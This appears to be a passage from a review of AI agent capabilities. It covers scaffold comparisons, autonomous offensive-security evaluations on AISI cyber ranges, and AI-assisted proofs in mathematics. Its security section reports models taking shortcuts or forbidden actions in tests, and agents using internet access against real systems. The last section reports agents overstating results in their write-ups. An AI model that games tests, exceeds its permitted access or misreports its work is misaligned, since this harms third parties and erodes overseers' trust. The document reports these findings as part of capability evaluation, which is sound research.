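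### Eight configurations of one recent model

The most careful comparison on a single recent model is DeepSeek (2026), in which the developer tested its own open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in eight configurations of six scaffolds, with the same settings and tasks throughout. Each configuration attempted every task eight times on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and three times on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

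| Scaffold | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek's scaffold, minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek's scaffold, standard | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek's scaffold, with tools called from programs | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

The gaps are 8.7 and 6.5 points, well below the median gap in the older Terminal-Bench data. The two simplest scaffolds came first and second on both tests. Each gives the model one tool, which runs commands, while the standard version of DeepSeek's own scaffold starts with 26 tools. The extra features did not help this model and may have lowered its scores.

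DeepSeek has an interest in the result, since it makes one of the scaffolds and wants to show that its model works in any of them. But a scaffold from another developer scored highest on DeepSWE. DeepSeek trained the model on many tools and formats, so other models may be more sensitive to the choice of scaffold. It also tested four versions of Claude Code, whose scores differed by at most 1.4 points, so the larger gaps between scaffolds are unlikely to be noise.

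A gap of 6.5 points can still matter near the top of a scale. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model failed 9.4 per cent of the time in the best scaffold and 15.9 per cent in the worst, which is 1.7 times as often. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged over 20 points, but it failed only 1.4 times as often in the worst scaffold as in the best. The tests differ, so these ratios don't establish a trend, but whether the gap between scaffolds appears to be shrinking depends partly on whether one counts successes or failures.

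The combined evidence supports a narrower claim than Mehtiyev and Assunção's. A more elaborate scaffold adds little once a model can comfortably do a task with a few basic tools. Better models can do more tasks this way, but on longer or less familiar work the scaffold can still make a difference of 10 or 20 points.

### Security scaffolds on a fixed model

Software benchmarks may not be a good guide to security, where specialists have built their own scaffolds. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) tested five scaffolds with the same model, alias2-mini, on 33 capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench. Most of its authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the model, two of the scaffolds and a system that combines several scaffolds.

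| Scaffold | Type | Solved, of 33 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | General coding agent | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex | General coding agent | 15 | $1,713 |
| Mistral Vibe | General coding agent | 10 | $970 |
| GCAI | Security scaffold from Alias Robotics | 10 | $1,279 |
| CAI | Security scaffold from Alias Robotics | 7 | $727 |
| Four scaffolds sharing findings | Combined system from Alias Robotics | 19 | $5,480 |

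The two best individual scaffolds were general coding agents that anyone can install. The company's specialist scaffolds did worse, and this result is more believable because it runs against the company's commercial interest. GCAI is an exception to the success of simple scaffolds. It has only about 1,300 lines of code, and it solved five fewer challenges than Claude Code and Codex, even though an automated process had refined it on Cybench challenges.

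Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues emphasise the combined system, in which four scaffolds work in parallel and post findings to a shared board, much as Cairn's workers do. In a useful control, the four scaffolds ran in parallel without the board and solved 17 of the 33 challenges for $7,322. The board seems to have saved money, but the two extra challenges solved with it could easily be due to chance.

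They chose a mid-level model because they reasoned that a frontier model would solve the easier challenges in any scaffold, which would shrink the differences they wanted to measure. By that reasoning, the choice of scaffold should matter less with a stronger model, on challenges of this kind, than the table suggests.

### What this means for people who can't build a scaffold

A non-expert will usually use a finished product, so the relevant gap is how far that product scores below the best alternative. In the security comparison, no other single scaffold outscored Claude Code or Codex. With DeepSeek's model on DeepSWE, Claude Code was 4.4 points behind the leader and Codex was 8.6 behind. The gap was largest on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 18.4 points below the model's best result.

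A novice may be able to avoid such a loss without building anything. The scaffold that led on DeepSWE is short, public and ready to use, so a novice could simply choose it. Public leaderboards help users choose a scaffold for programming, but they help less with unusual tasks, where users must try several scaffolds and judge which did best.

A better model can also make up for a mediocre scaffold. In Guo and colleagues' table, mini-SWE-agent scores 52.8 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8 per cent with Opus 4.5. That 24-point gain is larger than almost any effect of scaffold choice described above, and the user only has to select the newer model. Getting access to a strong model is therefore probably a bigger barrier than building a scaffold, at least for tasks with a clear goal and an automatic grader. This is in some tension with Anthropic's view that scaffolding will distinguish attackers,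 although real attacks may resemble the long projects in AgencyBench more than single bug fixes.

Users may also be able to have a model build the scaffold for them. Hao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write and revise scaffolds for a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, after inspecting its attempts at about 20 practice tasks in each field. Across 13 sets of programming, data analysis, mathematics and digital assistance tasks, GPT-5 mini averaged 66.2 per cent with these scaffolds, compared with 60.1 per cent with the best of three human designs. The human designs were general prompting methods, so the comparison doesn't show that a model can build better scaffolds than a specialist. When GPT-5 mini wrote the scaffolds itself, they did no better than the human designs in most fields. The method also required a verifier for every practice task, which a novice may be unable to supply.

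## Tests of agents working alone on security tasks

Security is a convenient field for testing agents without a user, because the tester can hide a string in the task and use a short program to check whether the agent produces it. Government institutes and companies have run such tests on many successive models, so the record is unusually detailed. But the scores come in different units, and all of them depend on how much the tester was willing to spend.

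### How the scores are computed

The simplest score is the share of challenges that an agent solves. Testers usually run each challenge several times, then report either the average success rate or the share of challenges solved at least once. The second figure is usually higher, because repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, uses both. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once and had an average success rate of 59 per cent on a set of longer scenarios.

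The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its challenges by the experience a person would need to solve them. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest level suits a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest requires ten or more years in the field. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI measured a 73 per cent success rate at that level for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first released only to selected organisations.

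Cyber ranges allow partial credit because testers count the steps an agent completes, then average the count over several attempts. The Last Ones, the AISI range with the longest public record, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Results can vary widely between attempts with the same model. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over its first ten attempts, but three of those completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18.

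Every score also depends on how many tokens the agent is allowed to use. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per challenge when comparing models over time, and 100 million per attempt on The Last Ones. A failure at such a limit may only mean that the agent needed more tokens.

### The Last Ones

AISI first used the range to compare seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged about 16. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps, and AISI saw no levelling off. The best single attempt by any model completed 22 steps.

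Non-experts can spend more on tokens without any technical skill. At the prices AISI reports, a full 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so anyone who could set up the test could also have paid for the tokens used to complete the extra six steps.

Newer models then completed the whole attack. The table gives results with the 100-million-token limit. A dash means AISI's reports don't give the average as a number.

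| Model | Released | Average steps, of 32 | Complete attacks, of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |

The later version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. This range simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the first version had never completed it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with AISI's American counterpart, states that by the time Kimi K3 came out in July, the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps on The Last Ones, and the best two completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

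Ten attempts are too few to rank models with similar scores. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI's count for GPT-5.5 also differs between reports. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a critique of policies that limit access to particular models, cites AISI's April figure of 2 in 10, but AISI later gave 3 in 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics doubted Mythos Preview was exceptional because GPT-5.5 had similar scores. Results on the range can't settle that dispute, but they do show a large improvement since GPT-4o, which rarely got past the second step with the smaller budget.

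### Zero Energy

The Last Ones has weak defences, and its designers planted a route to the goal. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many recommended defensive practices, and it has no planted route. The agents received only an objective.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models reached the objective in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

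| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, less than AISI's usual limit for The Last Ones. With twelve successes out of twelve, the true success rate could still be as low as about 78 per cent, but even that is far above any rate in the earlier table, and this network was harder. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

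A configuration error made the test easier than AISI had planned, because it let the agents reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the machines meant to block them. AISI also tested the models with their safeguards switched off, so a member of the public who gave the released version the same objective might get a refusal.

### The length of task an agent can finish

A range result applies to one network, so researchers who want a general trend use a time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software engineering.

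Researchers first time experts on a set of tasks, or ask them to estimate the times. They then run the agent on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. A simple version of the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Suppose *h* is 3 hours and *k* is 1. The agent then has an 80 per cent chance on tasks of 45 minutes and a 20 per cent chance on tasks of 12 hours. The same agent therefore has a horizon of 3 hours or 45 minutes, depending on the success rate the researcher chooses. The horizon also has nothing to do with how long the agent itself works.

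In *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied the method to five sets of security tasks. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 6 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every five months. He called the work a rough research note. He listed its limitations in *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), including that each model had only one try at each task.

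Lyptus Research, the Australian non-profit that grew out of this work, followed with a larger study in 2026. Peters writes in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering* that it was based on a study of ten professional security practitioners. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 and every 5.7 months from 2024. With 2 million tokens per task, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50 per cent horizon of about three hours.

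Going from 6 minutes to three hours takes about five doublings, which would take more than two years at either study's rate. The two measurements were less than a year apart, so most of the difference must come from the change in tasks, attempts and methods. The trend within each study is therefore more informative than a comparison of their levels.

The token budget affects these results too. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. Part of that rise may come from the second attempt alone, because the researchers did not rerun the successful tasks, some of which could have failed the second time.

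At a stricter success rate of 80 per cent, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or less than threefold growth a year.

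Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by so much that the test could no longer measure them properly. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. Fitting a curve requires some failures to show where an agent's ability runs out, and there were almost none. AISI keeps the low token limit and a simple scaffold partly because it could not calculate a horizon without the limit.

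### How far open-weight models lag

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, so how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models roughly indicates how long a capability stays under some control. *Import AI 452*, an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, reports the Lyptus study's estimate that GLM-5 lagged by 5.7 months. The doubling time was also 5.7 months, so GLM-5's horizon was about half as long as that of the best closed models.

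AISI found a similar lag using different tests. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months before it, on short challenges, but on the ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on short challenges and did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

Kimi K3's results further show how hard it is to choose a single number. It completed The Last Ones once, about three months after Mythos Preview first did, but its average of 17 steps is closer to that of Opus 4.6, which came out five months before Kimi K3. On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, while the leading models achieved it on 20 tasks on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*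 found no verified solutions by the model on a set of challenges that use real systems.

A lag of four to seven months is a fair summary for routine tasks, but it may not hold for the newest abilities. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Low prices also widen access. AISI estimated that, at list prices, a full range attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro gets less far, but a user could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6. Repeated attempts only help if the model sometimes gets past the point where it usually stalls.

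### A judgement that later results have overtaken

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence written for governments by a large group of researchers, judged that agents could not reliably carry out long attack sequences. The results available when it came out in February support that. No model had completed The Last Ones, and the best attempt had stopped ten steps short.

Mythos Preview's three completions in April showed that an agent could carry out such a sequence, though not reliably. Success in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts by July weakened the report's judgement that agents could not do so reliably, and the Zero Energy results in December showed that it no longer held for simulated networks without human defenders. It is still unknown whether agents can do the same against an organisation whose staff are watching, so the report's judgement may still hold there.

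GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges, which require finding new flaws in real software and hardware, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Either the samples are small or the human-assigned difficulty levels don't match what agents find difficult. The zeros in the last row are therefore weaker evidence of a fixed limit than they look.

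### What the test targets lack

Nobody defended any of these networks. Zero Energy had automated protection, which The Last Ones lacks, but no security staff or response to an intrusion. AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent updates. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. A security team would have a lot of time to notice an intruder who experiments for 15 hours, but these tests can't show how often it would.

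The agents also knew what they were looking for. A CTF player knows that a flag exists and can be reached, so persistence usually works, whereas a real attacker may spend days on a system with no usable weakness. Zero Energy removed the planted route, which makes its result stronger, but the testers still chose the target, defined success and gave the agents a connection to the network. The 32 steps of The Last Ones begin after the attacker has gained access.

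Some scores may reflect memorised solutions, because many public challenges come from past competitions whose players published their answers, and a model may have read them in training. ExploitBench carries a similar risk because it uses known flaws. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on it. In a separate test with more recently disclosed flaws, the model also found two previously unknown ones, which it cannot have memorised. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation for the Zero Energy results, because AISI built the range itself and the models solved it the first time it was used.

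An agent can also capture a flag without solving the problem as intended. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, five leading models used shortcuts or forbidden actions in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of AISI's test runs. A real attacker would have no reason to avoid shortcuts, but a shortcut that exploits a fault in the test environment wouldn't work anywhere else.

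The tests are also becoming too easy. Once most strong models pass a test, it can no longer rank them or show how fast they are improving. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that CTFs may be close to that point and calls for environments with active defenders.

More realistic tests carry their own risk. AISI had given agents internet access to match what an attacker would have. In a few runs, agents used it to act against real systems, and AISI paused its highest-risk security tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls under which most testing resumed around the start of October. The controls are sensible but may leave a tested agent with fewer resources than a criminal's agent would have.

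Testing models without specialist scaffolds can also make agents look weaker than they are. The consulting firm Booz Allen set 18 models against a live corporate network, and only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. When the firm gave a specialist attack scaffold to the model it had ranked 15th, that model matched the leader, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk. The firm has an interest in that conclusion because it sells security services to the US government, but the result is consistent with the wide performance gaps between scaffolds found elsewhere on long tasks.

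### Why an agent's score is not a novice's gain

AISI's "technical non-expert" level describes how hard a task is for a person. A model that solves every task at that level can do what a data analyst might do alone, but that result doesn't show how much more the analyst could do with the model's help.

An agent that gets only halfway through The Last Ones could still greatly extend what novices can do, because most of them would probably complete almost none of it unaided. If a patient beginner with a search engine could solve an easy challenge, an agent may add little there even with a perfect score.

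Expert help can also change an agent's result. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes a system that succeeded on all nine cases with expert assistance and on none autonomously. The assistance drew on months of design work and specialist knowledge of software flaws. This may mean that novices gain little from such a system, because they can't supply the missing skill. The paper argues in response that governments worry mainly about capable groups, and that a scaffold is available to everyone once somebody publishes it. This argument works for skill that a designer can build into software, but less well for judgement that an expert must exercise on each new target.

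The expert's share of the work is shrinking, however. On Zero Energy, the agents needed only an objective and a starting connection, and the median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. A novice with these, the money and a model that did not refuse would have had little left to do. This gives better grounds for expecting large uplift than any CTF score, but no novice took part in the test. A real user would still have to find a target and get a connection to it, and might interrupt a run that was going well. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

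## Agents in mathematics and other research

A captured flag shows that an agent got into a system. Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language line by line, whoever or whatever produced it. Someone who can't follow the proof can still rely on the result. Most research has no such test, so comparing mathematics with other fields should suggest how much machine checking matters to people without training.

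### Proposing, checking and revising

Mathematicians often find a result by proposing an idea, checking it, and using the way it fails to form the next one. An agent can do the same, with a program as the check. For example, it might test the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the claim is false. The agent might then propose that the formula never gives a prime when n is a positive multiple of 41. This is true because, if n = 41k, the formula equals 41 × (41k² + k + 1), and both factors are greater than 1.

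The two results need different checks. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that the formula fails at 40. The second result covers infinitely many numbers, so someone has to check the proof. Here the proof is one line of algebra, but checking a research proof can take a specialist a long time. An agent that had stopped testing at 39 would have had forty successful examples, and might have written a persuasive but incorrect proof that the formula always works.

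A common shortcut is to ask a language model to check the proof. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that models used this way miss many errors and flag others that don't exist. Missed errors matter most when correct proofs are rare. In the invented example below, 5 of 1,000 attempts at hard problems produce a correct proof, and every check approves all five.

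| Check | Wrong proofs approved | Chance that an approved proof is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 995 | 0.5% |
| Model that passes 10% of wrong proofs | about 100 | 5% |
| Model that passes 1% of wrong proofs | about 10 | 33% |
| Proof assistant | 0 | 100% |

An expert could read the hundred or so proofs that the weaker model approves and discard the bad ones, but a novice can't tell which are bad and would be wrong to believe any particular one.

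A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is the most widely used in these cases. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls it a far more stringent test than asking another model whether an argument looks convincing, but adds that experts must still check what the formal theorem states. Lean would accept a proof of a theorem even if somebody had written its conditions so that no number could meet them.

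### How ShannonProver contains its agents' errors

*ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that writes security proofs in cryptography. Such a proof shows that nobody can break an encryption scheme without also breaking something simpler that cryptographers already trust. The scaffold relies on EasyCrypt, a proof assistant made for these proofs.

A human cryptographer first writes the specification, which defines the scheme, what counts as breaking it, and the theorem to prove. An agent called the decomposer splits the theorem into smaller statements, or lemmas. Other agents try to prove each lemma by sending commands to EasyCrypt, which either accepts a command or returns an error. If they can't prove a lemma, the decomposer splits it further or changes the plan.

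The agents make many mistakes. Ma and colleagues saw some expand a definition too early, so that useful lemmas no longer applied. Others chose an irrelevant lemma because its name was familiar, or abandoned a good one after a few rejected commands. These mistakes waste time, but they can't end up in a finished proof because EasyCrypt rejects every invalid proof. Unlike Cairn, ShannonProver builds its search only from steps that a proof assistant has accepted.

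Much of the scaffold is meant to reduce wasted time. An ordinary program works out which lemmas apply at each point and fills in routine details. Another program runs several agents on different lines of argument, starts a fresh one when an agent stalls, and records dead ends. With this help, ShannonProver completed a proof for the encryption scheme MEE-CBC in two hours and one for ChaCha20-Poly1305 in about five. Experts had spent a few person-weeks on the first and, by Ma and colleagues' estimate, a few person-months on the second. A single agent working directly with EasyCrypt could handle simple textbook schemes but failed on proofs as large as modern standards require. The scaffold therefore mattered for long proofs, as scaffolds did for long programming projects.

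A novice would still struggle to use ShannonProver, because writing the specification takes a cryptographer. If the specification left out a realistic kind of attack, EasyCrypt would certify a correct theorem that gave users false confidence.

### Three conjectures refuted in 2026

AI refuted three well-known conjectures in 2026. In each case, an AI company's staff ran the model.

| Conjecture | Who chose the problem | System | Scaffold | Who checked the result |
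|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance (May) | Presumably OpenAI | Unreleased OpenAI model | Unclear | Nine outside mathematicians |
| Jacobian, in three or more dimensions (July) | Akhil Mathew, a mathematician | Claude Fable 5 | Unclear | Several groups, using Lean and other software |
| Polynomial Hirsch (November) | Presumably OpenAI, from a known list | Unreleased OpenAI model | Unclear | Lean |

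The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the largest number grows only slightly faster than n, and OpenAI's model produced a proof that it can grow faster than he conjectured. The Decoder reported in May that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

The Jacobian conjecture is the claim that if a map uses polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another, and can be reversed near every point, then it can be reversed as a whole. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample he had found with Claude Fable 5. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that Mathew, of the University of Chicago, had suggested the problem to Alpöge.

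The counterexample is short enough to check by hand. Tao (2026) writes out the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. Its third coordinate, 2x − 3x²y − x³z, equals 0 at the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The other two coordinates also agree at these points, so all three have the same output and the map cannot be reversed as a whole. A brief calculation confirms that it is reversible near every point. Finding the counterexample was much harder. A random search would have had to satisfy about 1,300 equations at once with far fewer coefficients to adjust, and Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have worked.

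Someone had independently verified the map in Lean by the next morning, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, did the same in another proof assistant, Isabelle. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, knew only that Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to find the map. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he showed how someone could have found a counterexample with elementary mathematics and no AI.

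The third result is a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by OpenAI's model. A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, and its diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between the two corners that are farthest apart. The conjecture states that the diameter is at most a polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. Nobody could check the disproof by writing out an example. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, passes on a chatbot's estimate that the smallest polytope in the proof has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Huiberts works on such problems but had not looked at the proof, and believed the result because it had a Lean certificate, as a novice could also have done.

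The problem was already famous among specialists. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls that he made it the subject of an open online collaboration in 2010 and later put it on a list of projects for people working with AI. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the model used, what instructions it received or how far researchers steered it. Without those details, we cannot tell how much expertise went into the result.

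Experts increasingly depend on machine checking too. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 188 papers by an unreleased OpenAI model in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related fields, and marks the groups of results that have a Lean version. OpenAI warns that some of the rest "could have issues". Specialists can look for those issues themselves, but the Lean mark is the only practical guide for anyone else.

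### Amateurs and Erdős's problems

The best-documented result by someone without training came from Liam Price, a 23-year-old who had not been to university. A public website collects more than 1,000 problems that Erdős left. In April 2026, Price gave number 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro through a ChatGPT subscription and got a proof from a single prompt, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) notes that he supplied only the statement of the problem.

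The problem concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another. For example, 4, 6 and 9 form a primitive set, but 3 and 6 do not. A set's score is the sum of 1/(a log a) over every number a in it. The set of all primes has the highest score, about 1.64. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured in 1966 that the score can't be much more than 1 if all the numbers are large, but nobody had proved a limit below about 1.40. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) proves the conjecture using a method suggested by the model's output.

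Their method starts from a large number and repeatedly divides it by a randomly chosen factor. For instance, 12 has a 28 per cent chance of becoming 6, a 28 per cent chance of becoming 3 and a 44 per cent chance of becoming 4. Each number in the chain divides all the earlier ones, so the chain can include at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of the chain hitting each member therefore add up to at most 1. With well-chosen starting points, the chance of hitting a large number a is close to 1/(a log a), so the set's score can't be much above 1.

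Price chose the problem and wrote the prompt. He told Scientific American he hadn't known what the problem was and that the model produced "what looked like a right solution". He sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge, who saw its importance and alerted experts. Jared Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had tried to prove the conjecture, said the raw output was quite poor and an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao then shortened the proof.

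Price is one of eight authors of the resulting paper. According to the paper, an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro generated the first proof, a similar run solved a second Erdős problem, and people contributed more to some of the other results. The human authors wrote and reviewed the final proofs. Barreto also obtained a Lean check using software from Math, Inc. Price, an amateur, got an accepted result with a public tool, but the expertise he lacked came in afterwards. He needed no specialist scaffold, only a chatbot subscription that an AI researcher had given him.

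In a second case, Jarred Sumner, a non-mathematician on Anthropic's staff, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model ran in Claude Code, a scaffold anyone can install, but outsiders could not use the model itself. The hypothesis states that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Anthropic reported in August that the model had failed to prove it but had raised the known minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent.

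The model's first 650 ideas all failed. After Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 other agents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going", which seems to have helped because the model's output had been sceptical about making progress. Unlike most amateurs, Sumner had mathematicians as colleagues, and two of them at Anthropic examined the result. Two outside experts looked at the paper, and another member of staff worked with Claude on a Lean version.

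In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, which made the new bound obsolete. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge had steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Expertise may explain the difference between Sumner's result and Alpöge's, but the comparison is weak because three months separated the announcements and the two men may have used different models.

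Nobody seems to have published how often amateur attempts fail. Price and Barreto began in late 2025 by giving randomly chosen open problems to a free version of ChatGPT, which suggests that they made many attempts and didn't particularly expect success. Scientific American adds that many AI solutions to Erdős problems were less original than they first appeared.

Failures are hard to count without a verifier. In February, the mathematicians behind a test called First Proof posed questions whose answers only they knew, and anyone could submit AI solutions. Castelvecchi reported in May that Lean had verified only one submission, that people had verified some others by hand, and that the rest remained uncertain. Price and Barreto routinely have ChatGPT look for errors in its own proof and try again until it reports none. This kind of check can leave a novice with mostly false proofs.

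The limits on formal checking have loosened quickly, however. Castelvecchi wrote that software could translate problem 1196 into Lean automatically, which was rare because Lean covered only part of mathematics. The Riemann proof appeared in Lean six months later. Alexeev and colleagues also used Codex to produce a Lean version of another of their proofs. An amateur could now in principle get both the idea and its formal version from public tools, but someone would still need to confirm that the formal theorem matched the original problem.

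### Research without a quick verifier

New methods for training AI models are harder to check, because testing one means training a model with it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked agents to match a training method that people had recently devised and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both agents overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

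Claude Fable 5 had helped refute the Jacobian conjecture three months earlier. It worked with an expert user then but alone in Epoch AI's test, so the kind of task may not be the only reason for the difference in results. Still, a model that can help settle a famous problem in one field may contribute very little in another.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues used human judges instead of a score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts such work with the narrow, easily verified tasks on which agents have made progress.

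With only two questions, agents that could satisfy the authors three times out of four would still fail both about 6 per cent of the time. The authors may also have favoured their own approach. But the result shows that an agent can complete every practical step of a project and still produce research that specialists don't accept.

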